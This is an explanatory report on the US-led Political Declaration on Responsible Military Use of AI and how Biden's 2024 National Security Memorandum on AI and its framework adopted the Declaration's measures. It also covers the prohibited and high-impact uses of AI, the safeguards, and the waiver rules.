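# The Political Declaration on Military AI and the Biden National Security Memorandum on AI

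## The Political Declaration and US rules on military AI before October 2024

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (the Declaration) is a non-binding statement by more than fifty states, led by the United States, on how armed forces should develop and use artificial intelligence (AI). On October 24, 2024, President Joe Biden issued NSM-25, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which directed the State Department to promote the Declaration's measures abroad. He also issued the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), under which US military use of AI "shall adhere" to those measures. President Donald Trump rescinded and replaced NSM-25 on June 5, 2026, with the White House's *National Security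 Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

### Origins of the Declaration

The State Department unveiled the Declaration on February 16, 2023 in The Hague, at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea organized. Representatives of 57 governments at the summit, including China's, also agreed on a separate "call to action", which made a general promise to continue the discussion and invited states to write national policies. The Declaration was more detailed and reflected US policy more closely. According to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note in the American Journal of International Law, it turned AI principles that the Pentagon had adopted in 2020, and that NATO had echoed in its own, into an international document. The first version listed twelve practices. Eight months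 later, the United States had still not announced any endorsing states. *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, identified this lack of announced support as the version's main failing because it left the United States largely speaking alone.

Part of the difficulty was an older dispute over a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons. A United Nations expert group in Geneva had been discussing these weapons for years, and a clear majority of states wanted a binding agreement. But the group works by consensus, and the United States was among the governments that opposed one, arguing that existing law already covers these weapons and that states mainly need guidance on applying it. Campaigners for a treaty therefore saw the Declaration as a rival project. An official of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that seeks a ban, called it "the most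 backwards position seen from any state, in years". US officials replied that they did not want to bypass Geneva. One of them told Breaking Defense for *40-plus countries convening next week to thrash out ‘responsible AI’* (2024) that disagreement there should not stop governments from making progress elsewhere. The Declaration does not prohibit any weapon, but it covers many military uses of AI that the Geneva talks never addressed.

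The revised version followed in November 2023. Its drafters had cut the number of measures from twelve to ten and removed a passage on nuclear weapons. Unlike the first version, it had the support of other countries. Vice President Kamala Harris announced on November 1 that 32 states had endorsed it.

### What an endorsing state promises

The Declaration applies to "military AI capabilities", a phrase much wider than weapons. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a commentary on the text, count payroll, recruiting and promotion software among them, along with intelligence systems and programs that help commanders decide. (Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons, helped develop the Declaration, and the two wrote the commentary partly to promote it.) Under the ten measures, states should:

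- **A.** have their armed forces adopt the principles and put them into practice;
- **B.** take steps, such as legal reviews, to keep military AI within international law, and consider how AI could better protect civilians;
- **C.** have senior officials oversee the development and deployment of high-consequence systems, including weapons;
- **D.** work to minimize unintended bias;
- **E.** ensure that the people who develop, deploy and use the systems take appropriate care;
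- **F.** develop systems with methods, data and documentation that their own defense personnel can understand and audit;
- **G.** train those who use or approve a system to know its limits and to resist automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without thought;
- **H.** give each system an explicit, well-defined use and engineer it for that use;
- **I.** test systems rigorously throughout their lives, and check that self-learning systems keep their critical safety features;
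- **J.** build in safeguards against failure, such as the ability to notice unintended behavior and switch the system off.

"Appropriate" or "appropriately" occurs in six of the Declaration's ten measures, and each government decides for itself what is appropriate. Steene and Jenks defend this looseness as proportionality, because a failure with grave consequences calls for stricter testing and stronger safeguards than a trivial one. They also explain that measure D is limited to "unintended" bias because some bias is deliberate. For example, an army short of air defense officers might build a promotion tool that favors them. Measure F gives nobody outside a state's own defense establishment a right to inspect anything. Measure C covers developing and deploying a system but not using it, which is covered by measures B, E and G.

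The Declaration is non-binding, so it neither changes nor adds to an endorsing state's duties under international law. Its ten measures are worded with "should", and six further commitments with "will". Under the latter, endorsing states will implement the measures, make their commitment public and release "appropriate information" about how they carry it out, support other efforts toward responsible use, keep talking to one another, refine the measures or add new ones, and promote them to the rest of the world. These commitments are political, and the Declaration provides for no inspections, reporting timetable or penalties. A government that skipped the training in measure G might face awkward questions from its partners but would not have broken a treaty. The fundamental principles of the law of war, however, bind every state, whether or not it endorsed the Declaration.

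### Endorsements and the first plenary

The list of endorsing states grew quickly at first. *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023), a Pentagon news report of November 22, 2023, gave the number as 47. It was 54 in March 2024 and 56 in October 2024. The latest count, in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), is 58 as of November 27, 2024. The service updated the document in March 2026 but did not include a newer number.

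By March 2024 the Declaration's endorsers extended beyond the usual US allies and included Japan, Germany, Turkey, Hungary, Singapore, Ukraine, Libya, Malawi and San Marino. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea had not endorsed it, nor had India or most Arab and Muslim-majority countries. The Declaration could therefore help friendly militaries adopt common practices, but it placed no restraint, even a political one, on the states Washington regards as its main military rivals.

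The endorsing states held their first plenary meeting on March 19 and 20, 2024, at the University of Maryland. The State Department organized it with the Pentagon, and CISSM, a research center at the university, co-hosted it. CISSM's *Global Leaders Convene at UMD to Advance Responsible AI* records 161 representatives from 60 countries, some of them online, and one new endorsement during the meeting. Forty-six of the governments present had endorsed the Declaration, and 14 came as observers. South Korea, Ukraine and the Netherlands described how they were turning the measures into national policy, and Pentagon staff demonstrated their Responsible AI Toolkit, a public set of online resources for officials who manage AI projects. One recurring worry was that biased data could lead a military system to misidentify noncombatants.

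Delegates divided the follow-up work among three groups, as Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024) reported:

| Working group | Leaders | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance | United States and Bahrain | H, I and J: defined uses, testing, safeguards against failure |
| Accountability | Canada and Portugal | E, F and G: appropriate care, auditable documentation, training |
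| Oversight | Austria | B, C and D: legal review, senior oversight, unintended bias |

The United States took the most technical group because it had most to add there, according to Madeline Mortelmans, then the acting assistant secretary of defense for strategy. Austria's role is more surprising because in 2018 it had joined Brazil and Chile in proposing negotiations on a binding instrument for autonomous weapons. At least one government therefore saw work on the Declaration as compatible with seeking a treaty. Mortelmans said the aim was to ensure that the Declaration was "not just a piece of paper". The groups were to work for a year and report to a second plenary in 2025, and US officials hoped to hold plenaries every year indefinitely.

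### The Pentagon's rules for autonomous weapons

Endorsing the Declaration required little new from the Pentagon. On January 25, 2023, three weeks before the Hague summit, the Department of Defense had reissued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, its policy on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, first issued in 2012. The directive restates the department's five AI ethical principles of 2020, and much of the Declaration repeats them nearly word for word. The "Reliable" principle, for instance, calls for explicit, well-defined uses and for testing across a system's entire life cycle, as do the Declaration's measures H and I. The "Governable" principle matches measure J, including the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

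The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that a human operator has selected. Both kinds must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. The Congressional Research Service explains that this means human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to employ the weapon, rather than manual control of it, and that the appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation. An officer who sends out a weapon that later picks its own target can therefore comply, provided that the officer has used it with appropriate care and within the law of war.

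US policy allows autonomous weapons but makes them harder to approve, although some news reports have said it bans them. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins. The weapon needs a second round of approval before the military fields it, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, missions or intended targets triggers a new review.

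The senior review has sizable exceptions. It does not cover semi-autonomous weapons, or autonomous defenses that operators supervise and that protect bases, ships or vehicles by engaging objects rather than people, for example when too many missiles arrive too fast for a human to handle each one. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need. Congress added a small check in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2024, which requires the secretary to notify the defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive. That provision became more relevant in June 2026, when Trump ordered an update of the directive.

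The directive's main limitation as a general policy on military AI is that it covers only weapon systems, and it excludes cyber capabilities and unarmed platforms. It would usually not cover a program that sorts surveillance footage and suggests targets to a human analyst, although such a program can affect who dies in a strike and plainly falls under the Declaration.

### The gap in the civilian rules

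The rest of the government received its AI rules from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office. On March 28, 2024, OMB issued a memorandum known as M-24-10 and titled *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which required each agency to appoint a chief AI officer and to follow minimum safeguards for AI that affects people's rights or safety. Most agencies also had to publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses, though the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies did not. The memorandum did not apply to AI "when it is being used as a component of a National Security System". OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21 in 2025.

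Federal law (44 U.S.C. 3552(b)(6)) defines a national security system as an information system, run by an agency or on its behalf, that involves intelligence activities, code-making or code-breaking for national security, command and control of military forces, or equipment that is an integral part of a weapon. A system also qualifies if it handles classified information or is critical to the direct fulfillment of a military or intelligence mission, a category that excludes routine business software for payroll, finance, logistics and personnel. Because the definition applies to individual systems rather than whole agencies, a Pentagon payroll program would normally fall under M-24-10, while an intelligence database at a civilian department would not.

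In its summary of public comments on the draft, OMB (2024) recorded that a number of people found the exclusion's definition too broad and feared that an agency could use it to exempt systems from the rules. The worry was reasonable, since the excluded systems include those that inform surveillance and targeting, where a mistake can lead to someone losing their liberty or life. Existing law still applied to these systems, the Pentagon had its ethical principles, and the intelligence agencies had their own AI ethics framework, but there was no common set of requirements across the government for national security uses of AI.

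Section 4.8 of Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on October 30, 2023, gave the national security adviser and a deputy chief of staff 270 days to submit a proposed national security memorandum on AI (Federal Register, 2023). The memorandum was to cover AI outside the scope of M-24-10, both in national security systems and in other military or intelligence uses. It had to require specific risk-management practices for uses that might affect the rights or safety of US persons and, "in appropriate contexts", of non-US persons. It also had to address adversaries' use of AI. The deadline fell in late July 2024, and Biden signed the memorandum, NSM-25, about three months later.

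### The legal force of a presidential memorandum

A national security memorandum is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch, issued without a vote in Congress. Agency heads have to follow it because they answer to the president, and NSM-25 set deadlines and required yearly progress reports to the White House. Section 8 of NSM-25 states that the memorandum creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the United States, and the framework contains the same disclaimer. A traveler whom an agency had wrongly labeled a security threat with the help of AI could not sue over a breach of the memorandum and would need to rely on the Constitution or a statute.

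A new president can revoke a predecessor's executive directives with a signature. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. NSM-25, which that order had called for, was a separate instrument and remained in effect for more than sixteen months after the order was revoked.

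## October 2024: how the memorandum and its framework used the Declaration

NSM-25 runs to nearly 40 pages and refers to the Declaration only twice, both times in a section on diplomacy. Biden set three objectives in the memorandum: to lead the world in developing safe, secure and trustworthy AI; to use powerful AI for national security, with appropriate safeguards; and to keep building an international system for governing AI with allies and partners. When Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, introduced the memorandum, he stressed that the United States had to deploy AI in national security faster than its rivals, as Liang reported in *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (2024). The Declaration belonged to the international objective. *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024), a White House fact sheet, listed it among the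 agreements NSM-25 built on.

### Two instructions to the State Department

Section 5(c)(i) gave the State Department 120 days, until February 21, 2025, to write a strategy for advancing international norms on AI. The department had to work with the Pentagon and several other agencies. The strategy was to cover relations with allies, guidance on dealing with competitors, and an approach to bodies such as the United Nations and the G7.

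Under paragraph (A), the strategy had to promote shared definitions, norms and standards around the world. The White House wanted these to be "as consistent as possible" with US domestic rules, including Executive Order 14110 and M-24-10, and with international texts such as the G7's code of conduct for AI developers, the OECD's AI principles and a UN General Assembly resolution. The list of international texts ended with other frameworks that the United States supported, with the Declaration as a parenthetical example.

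Paragraph (B) dealt only with national security and gave the Declaration a larger role. It required the strategy to advance the Declaration's measures along with the memorandum's own norms and practices. A US diplomat could therefore offer a hesitant government the ten measures as a common text, and the new US internal rules as an example of how to carry them out.

US policy was also meant to shape international norms. Section 4.2(a)(vi) required US risk-management frameworks to reflect American leadership in winning international support for norms that reinforce the US approach. Domestic rules and the norms that the United States promoted abroad had to be consistent with each other.

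This was easy to arrange because so much of the Declaration came from the Pentagon. Steene and Jenks trace measure D to the department's "Equitable" principle, which calls for "deliberate steps" to minimize unintended bias. The February 2023 version kept "deliberate", but the November version has "proactive", as does NATO's equivalent principle. CNAS attributes most such changes to negotiation over individual words. So the text the White House sent back to the Pentagon in October 2024 was largely the Pentagon's own, with edits by other governments.

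### From a pledge to an order

The strongest reference is in the framework's Scope section, where the White House ordered that AI use in military contexts "shall adhere to the principles and measures" of the Declaration. This turned a political promise into an internal order. A Pentagon official who ignored the measures would have been disobeying the White House, though other endorsing governments gained no new right to complain.

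The order covered less than the pledge because the framework applies only to AI in national security systems. Routine business software at the Pentagon would normally fall outside the order, but the United States had promised to apply the ten measures to it.

The order also cites the version of the Declaration that the United States announced on November 9, 2023. On a literal reading, any measure that the endorsing states added later would not have bound US agencies until the framework was amended. The deputies committee of the National Security Council could make that change, or delete the "shall adhere" sentence, without a new presidential memorandum. *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives this easier procedure as one reason for having two separate documents.

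### Borrowed wording and missing measures

Both NSM-25 and the framework call for accountable military use of AI "within a responsible human chain of command and control". The phrase comes from the Declaration's preamble, which had included it since February 2023. An official told CSIS that the framework confirmed existing US policy that commanders are accountable for what their organizations do, whether or not AI plays an important role.

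Other passages are nearly as close. The framework's rule on using AI to estimate civilian casualties requires "rigorous testing and assurance" within a system's "well-defined uses" and across its life cycle, almost exactly as measure I does. It also calls for the responsible staff to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care", which resembles measure E. The safeguards for high-impact uses mention automation bias, a term added to the Declaration only in the November revision. This overlap does not prove that the framework's wording came from the Declaration, since much of the same language also appears in the Pentagon's principles.

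The table lists the measures of the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* beside the framework's closest specific requirements. It omits the general order to adhere to the Declaration.

| Measure | Nearest requirement in the framework | Clear counterpart? |
|---|---|---|
| A. Adopt the principles | Agencies must update their policies and train their staff in responsible use | Yes |
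| B. Legal reviews, protection of civilians | AI use must comply with international law | **Not for legal review of weapons**, or for using AI to protect civilians better |
| C. Senior oversight | Chief AI officers, governance boards, senior approval of uses with significant risks | Yes |
| D. Unintended bias | Agencies must identify and mitigate "unlawful discrimination or harmful bias" | Yes, in different terms |
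| E. Appropriate care | Human oversight of AI-based decisions, with clear accountability | Yes |
| F. Auditable methods and data | Agencies must document the origin and quality of data; a supplier's description is enough if they cannot see the data | In part |
| G. Training, automation bias | Operators must learn the system's limits; agencies must counter overreliance | Yes |
| H. Well-defined uses | A risk assessment must state the intended purpose | In part |
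| I. Testing throughout life | Realistic tests before use and regular monitoring afterward | Yes, except for self-learning systems |
| J. Safeguards against failure | Agencies must document possible failures and mitigate new risks | **Not for the ability to deactivate a system** |

Most of the requirements in the middle column applied only to high-impact uses. The framework only encouraged agencies to follow them for other uses, so the "shall adhere" sentence made testing and operator training compulsory there. That sentence also covered measures that the framework's detailed rules left out, such as legal reviews and deactivation, but the Declaration gives these two only as examples of steps a state could take. Steene and Jenks name training in the law of war and channels for reporting violations as other ways to satisfy measure B, and they point to the Pentagon's existing law of war program.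 An agency could therefore have adhered to the Declaration without a way to deactivate every system, if it had another appropriate safeguard.

### The exception for weapons

After listing high-impact uses, the framework leaves AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to Directive 3000.09 "and successor or related policies". The text better supports reading this as an exception to the safeguards for high-impact uses than as an exemption from the whole framework. The exception appears in the passage on those uses, where it spares weapons programs a second set of safeguards. The Scope section's order to adhere to the Declaration has no exception for weapons, which the Declaration expressly covers. On this reading, an autonomous weapon had to satisfy both the directive and the Declaration.

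In daily practice, the order added little to the directive. Steene and Jenks cite the directive's senior reviews as an example of what measure C calls for.

The order to adhere to the Declaration would have mattered more if the Pentagon had loosened the directive. Because the framework's exception extends to "successor" policies, a weaker version would have qualified without any amendment to the framework. But a new directive that dropped operator training, for example, would have conflicted with the order, which the Pentagon could not have canceled by itself. The order thus set a minimum standard for weapons policy, though a low one given the Declaration's loose wording.

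### Human control of nuclear decisions

The "shall adhere" sentence could not give US agencies a rule on nuclear weapons, because the version of the Declaration it cites has none. The earlier version, of February 2023, recommended that all states keep human control over nuclear weapons decisions. This was the second of its twelve measures, which are listed in Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*. The United States, Britain and France had already promised in July 2022, in a paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, to "maintain human control and involvement" in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions to use nuclear weapons. *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025), a study from the Stockholm peace research institute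 SIPRI, traces the Declaration's language to that paper.

According to CNAS, this measure was removed in November 2023 because many signatories felt that agreeing to limits on nuclear weapons would legitimize them. The official US account, as reported by Su and colleagues, was milder: consultations with allies had suggested that the subject needed "much more discussion". Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary of state responsible for arms control, wanted the norm to be widely adopted, even by countries without nuclear weapons. She argued, in remarks quoted by VOA, that it would become more real as more countries adopted it. CNAS expected the omission to have little effect on US policy, because the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had already committed the country to human control. It was concerned instead about the lost chance to restrain other countries, and proposed taking the rule to the five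 permanent members of the UN Security Council.

The wording appeared again in September 2024 at the second REAIM summit, in Seoul. Fortune (2024) reported that the summit's non-binding "Blueprint for Action" called it essential to maintain human control over nuclear use. About 60 of the roughly 100 countries present supported the document, including the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan. China attended but did not sign it.

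Six weeks later the framework turned the idea into a prohibition for US agencies. They may not use AI with the intent or purpose to "remove a human 'in the loop'" for actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. Liang notes that agencies could obtain waivers from some of the framework's safeguards, but not from this ban. The word "informing" extends the rule beyond the launch to the information that reaches the president, such as a warning of incoming missiles.

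The ban still leaves AI a large role. A program could sort satellite data for signs of an attack as long as a person remained involved, and the framework does not define how much that person must do. An officer with two minutes to confirm a machine's alert might count as being in the loop. Su and colleagues criticize existing approaches for leaving this undefined, and urge governments to discuss the precise degree of human control and to limit which kinds of AI may enter nuclear systems. They also describe a danger that such a ban would not address. If AI helps conventional weapons find mobile missile launchers, a country that fears losing its nuclear forces may be tempted to use those forces early in a crisis.

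CSIS also saw a diplomatic purpose in the prohibition. It complemented US overtures to China, and American officials had probably raised the subject at talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. After the Seoul summit, GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* reported that, according to the White House, China had refused to make such a commitment.

On November 16, 2024, Biden met President Xi Jinping in Lima. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the two leaders affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), Sullivan told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before. The statement is narrower than the US prohibition because it covers the decision but not the information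 behind it, and it provides no way to check compliance. Even so, China, which had not endorsed the Declaration, had agreed to a principle that the Declaration's endorsers had left out.

### An order without its own enforcement

No agency had to report on whether it was following the Declaration, and no official had the specific job of checking. The yearly reports under NSM-25 covered only the tasks the memorandum itself assigned, such as the State Department's strategy, so they did not cover the "shall adhere" sentence, which was in the framework. The framework's yearly inventory covered only high-impact uses.

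Critics found the same weakness in the rules as a whole. The American Civil Liberties Union objected that agencies could largely decide for themselves how to reduce risks, and one of its lawyers, Patrick Toomey, said the policy lacked transparency and independent oversight. The Atlantic Council's DFRLab collected comments from Toomey and other experts in *National Security Memorandum (NSM) on Artificial Intelligence*. They praised the commitment to responsible use but doubted that the accountability mechanisms were adequate. The objection is especially strong for the order to adhere, because the measures it invokes are so open to interpretation.

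The case for the order is that the United States was asking other armed forces to put the ten measures into practice, and would have had a harder time persuading them if it had not told its own forces to do the same. The framework was also a public step toward keeping the promises the United States had made by endorsing the Declaration. Inside the Pentagon, a lawyer or test engineer could have cited the order when a program manager wanted to skip a step.

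But the order added little to what the Pentagon's own policies already required, so it was weak evidence that the United States would accept limits it disliked. CNAS makes a similar point about endorsements, arguing that an agreement among governments that already agree only formalizes an existing norm.

The departments' own rules could have provided better evidence. Section 4.2(g) of NSM-25 required department heads to issue guidance in line with the framework within 180 days and to publish it as far as feasible. Foreign governments and outside experts could then have compared the Pentagon's guidance with the Declaration's ten measures. The guidance was due by April 22, 2025, three months into the next presidency.

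## The uses of AI that the framework prohibited or classed as high-impact

The framework set out three categories of AI use: prohibited purposes, "high-impact" uses allowed only with safeguards, and uses that affect federal personnel. Departments had to follow these lists in the guidance they owed by April 2025. The lists bound "covered agencies", which NSM-25 (White House, 2024) defined as the intelligence agencies and any other federal agency that uses AI as part of a national security system, except the Executive Office of the President. The rules covered AI already in service as well as new systems. A use outside all three categories needed none of the specific safeguards, but existing law still applied to it, as did the order to adhere to the Declaration if the use was military.

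### Nine prohibited purposes

The framework prohibited agencies from using AI "with the intent or purpose to" do any of nine things. The table includes the qualifiers, in bold, because several of the bans depend on them.

| Agencies could not use AI to | Type of rule |
|---|---|
| 1. Profile, target or track people's activities based **solely** on their exercise of legally protected rights, such as free expression and assembly | Outright ban, narrowly worded |
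| 2. **Unlawfully** suppress or burden the right to free speech or to legal counsel | Restates existing law |
| 3. **Unlawfully** disadvantage people because of their ethnicity, national origin, race, sex, gender, gender identity, sexual orientation, disability or religion | Restates existing law |
| 4. Detect, measure or infer a person's emotional state from data about that person, **except** for a lawful and justified reason, such as the health of consenting government staff | Lifts for a justified reason |
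| 5. Infer a person's religion, ethnicity, race, sexual orientation, disability, gender identity or political identity **solely** from biometric data, such as a face scan | Outright ban, narrowly worded |
| 6. Estimate collateral damage and casualties before a strike **without** rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff | Lifts when both conditions are present |
| 7. Make the **final** decision on a person's immigration status or entry into the United States | Outright ban |
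| 8. Produce and circulate reports or intelligence analysis based **solely** on AI output **without** sufficient warning to the reader | Lifts with a warning |
| 9. Remove a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons | Outright ban |

Only four of the nine items on the list were outright bans. The list still went further than the civilian rules, since OMB's memoranda on AI outside national security contained no categorical prohibitions, as the law firm Covington pointed out. The rules on unlawful censorship and discrimination forbade nothing that was legal before October 2024, but they made a breach of the law a breach of White House policy as well.

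Each prohibition on the list applied only when an agency used AI with the "intent or purpose" of doing what was banned. A watchlist program that wrongly flagged members of one ethnic group more often than others would not have broken the ban on discrimination unless the agency meant it to have that effect. The framework addressed unintended bias through its safeguards for high-impact uses.

Critics focused on the word "solely". In a collection of expert reactions published by Just Security, an online journal of national security law, Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center for Justice argued that agencies can usually cite some reason besides speech for targeting a person. Toomey of the ACLU agreed and added that the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security had long evaded similar limits this way. For example, an agency that tracked a protest organizer could also have cited the organizer's foreign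 travel. The objection is hard to answer because the framework does not say how much weight the additional factor must carry.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who helped write the Biden White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, was more hopeful. He told Just Security that he was encouraged to see any prohibited uses, especially emotion detection, despite the exception for "lawful and justified" reasons. He could not yet tell whether the exceptions would be rare cases or enormous holes.

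Officials defended the prohibitions as a way to speed up the use of AI. In the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach to Harnessing the Power of* (2024), one official said that agencies experiment less when they do not know what policy and law allow. Sullivan (2024), in *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, said that "uncertainty breeds caution" and compared the rules to early railroad safety standards, which let trains run faster. CSIS argued that officials in large bureaucracies fear for their careers if they break a regulation they have never heard of, and that a clear list reduces that fear.

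The argument is plausible for the ban on final immigration decisions, which an official can apply without a lawyer, but weaker for emotion detection, where the official must still decide what counts as a justified reason.

### High-impact uses

An AI use was high-impact if its output served as "a principal basis" for a decision or action that could create or worsen significant risks. The risks could be to national security or safety, to people's rights, liberties and privacy, or to democratic values and international norms. Agencies had to check every existing and planned use against this definition. To make that easier, the White House presumed a use to be high-impact if the AI controlled or "significantly influences" the outcome of any of seven activities:

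1. tracking or identifying people in real time, based solely on biometrics, for military or law enforcement action;
2. classifying someone as a known or suspected terrorist, an insider threat or another national security threat, to inform decisions that could affect the person's safety, liberty, job, immigration status or constitutional rights;
3. determining a person's immigration classification or entry into the United States, including asylum;
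4. any activity in Appendix I of OMB's memorandum M-24-10, if it takes place in the United States, affects US persons or bears on immigration;
5. designing, developing, testing, managing or decommissioning sensitive chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials or systems that someone could unintentionally turn into a weapon;
6. operating malicious software that lets AI, automatically and without human oversight, rewrite code in risky ways, spread by itself, or damage or disrupt critical infrastructure;
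7. using AI as the sole means of producing and circulating finished intelligence analysis.

The fourth item is by far the broadest. In the appendix, OMB listed 14 kinds of activity that affect safety and 14 that affect rights. They include controlling dams and electrical grids, "applying kinetic force" (physical force such as a missile strike), and forecasting crime, reading license plates and monitoring social media in police work. Because of the item's geographic limits, this presumption would not normally have covered an intelligence program that monitored the social media of foreigners abroad. Such a program would have been high-impact only if it met the general definition or another item on the list.

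In July 2024, the Brennan Center (2024) and eleven other civil-society groups asked the White House to ban or heavily restrict several uses of AI. The framework prohibited emotion recognition, with an exception, and classed predictive policing and social media monitoring as high-impact, at least within the United States. The groups' letter also included the selection of targets for military strikes, which neither of the framework's lists names.

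A reporter raised the same subject on the White House press call, noting that the United States was already using Maven, an AI targeting program, to support strikes in the Middle East. The officials referred to the framework, the Declaration and Directive 3000.09. Under the framework, a program that labeled a specific person a suspected terrorist, to help commanders decide whether to strike, would have fallen under the second item. A program that only picked out buildings or vehicles would have been covered only if it met the general definition.

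### One subject on two lists

Several subjects appear among both the prohibited and the high-impact uses because the White House banned an extreme version and regulated the rest. For example, AI could not make the final decision on an asylum claim, but it could score the claim for credibility and recommend that a human officer deny it, as long as the agency applied the safeguards for high-impact uses. The framework set no standard for how closely the officer had to examine the recommendation. An officer who approved hundreds of recommendations a day with little review might still have complied with the ban. The main protection against this was the set of safeguards against overreliance on AI.

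The framework treated intelligence reports similarly. It prohibited an analysis written entirely by AI unless it carried a sufficient warning. With that warning, the analysis was allowed, but it was still high-impact if it was a finished product. Emotion detection could also fall under both lists, since it appears in OMB's appendix. An agency with a lawful and justified reason to use it inside the United States would still have had to follow the safeguards.

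### Decisions about federal personnel

A separate category covered AI that served as "a significant basis" for decisions with a legal, material or similar effect on service members, civilian federal employees or people with a job offer from an agency. The White House presumed that three kinds of decision belonged here:

- hiring, including pay and benefits;
- promotion, demotion and dismissal;
- findings about job performance or about physical or mental health.

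These uses required all the safeguards for high-impact AI and four more. Agencies had to consult the workforce about the system, notify people and obtain their consent, tell them when AI had informed an adverse decision, and offer human review to anyone who wanted to dispute the result. The duty to tell people about adverse decisions applied only where other laws and policies allowed it. Qualifiers such as "as appropriate" and "where practicable" weakened the other three duties.

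The framework gave members of the public no such protection. An employee who lost access to classified information partly because of an AI system could expect to be told, but a traveler whom a similar system had placed on a watchlist could not. Toomey called the lack of notice and redress "a huge hole" and noted that OMB's rules for civilian AI provided for both. Secrecy can justify withholding some notices, since a warning might alert a real terrorist, but it does not explain why the framework set no minimum requirement for cases where disclosure would do no harm.

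### The minimum safeguards

Agencies had 180 days to begin applying twelve minimum practices to their high-impact AI. The practices started with a written risk and impact assessment. It had to identify the system's purpose, expected benefits and potential risks, and was supposed to show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives. The agency also had to examine whether the data were good enough for the task. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, the agency "should not use the AI".

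The next step was to test the system in a realistic context, to confirm that it worked as intended and that the agency had reduced the risks sufficiently. The White House encouraged small pilots before a wider release. Here too, an agency "should not" use a system that failed. "Should" is an odd choice, because these were the two points at which the process could have stopped a bad system, and the framework uses "must" for lesser matters such as documenting the source of data.

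An independent evaluation followed, though only "to the extent practicable". The reviewers could not have been directly involved in developing the system, but they could work for the agency that wanted to use it. The framework suggested the agency's own chief AI officer as one possible reviewer.

Agencies had to look for unlawful discrimination and harmful bias, including significant differences in accuracy between demographic groups. They had to train operators in each system's limits and likely failures, test them on what they learned, and guard against automation bias. For human oversight, agencies needed clear accountability for decisions based on AI and a procedure for referring difficult cases to senior leaders, but a person did not have to approve every output.

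The remaining practices applied mostly after the system entered service. Agencies had to monitor and test it regularly, have people review it periodically, deal with new risks and give staff a protected way to report unsafe or prohibited uses. Senior leaders had to approve uses that carried significant risks or could damage US foreign policy.

Each agency applied these practices separately. Ashley Deeks, a University of Virginia law professor and former White House legal adviser, proposed in Just Security that the National Security Council lead a joint review of high-impact operations, similar to the reviews that reportedly exist for targeted killings and offensive cyber operations. Such a review might have caught risks that an agency eager to use a system would have overlooked, but it would have been slow if it had covered every item in OMB's appendix.

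### Waivers

An agency's chief AI officer could waive one or more of the minimum practices for a specific system. The officer first had to consult the agency's civil liberties and privacy officials or other relevant officials, and explain in writing why following the practice would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety; create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations"; or cause exceptionally grave damage to national security.

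A waiver lasted at most one year, but the chief AI officer could renew it, and the framework set no limit on renewals. The officer had to inform the agency's leadership immediately, and the department head and the president's national security adviser within three days. No deputy could sign in the officer's place. CSIS observed that the procedure gave every chief AI officer in the national security agencies considerably more power.

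The framework also gave conflicting duties to a single official in each agency, who had to promote AI, remove barriers to its use, enforce the safeguards and decide when to waive them. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official, saw a problem in letting the intelligence community run the waiver process and grade "its own homework". The July letter had made the same comparison and asked for waivers to be strictly necessary and limited in time. The White House met the request for strict necessity less fully than the request for time limits, because each agency could decide for itself which impediments were unacceptable enough to justify a waiver.

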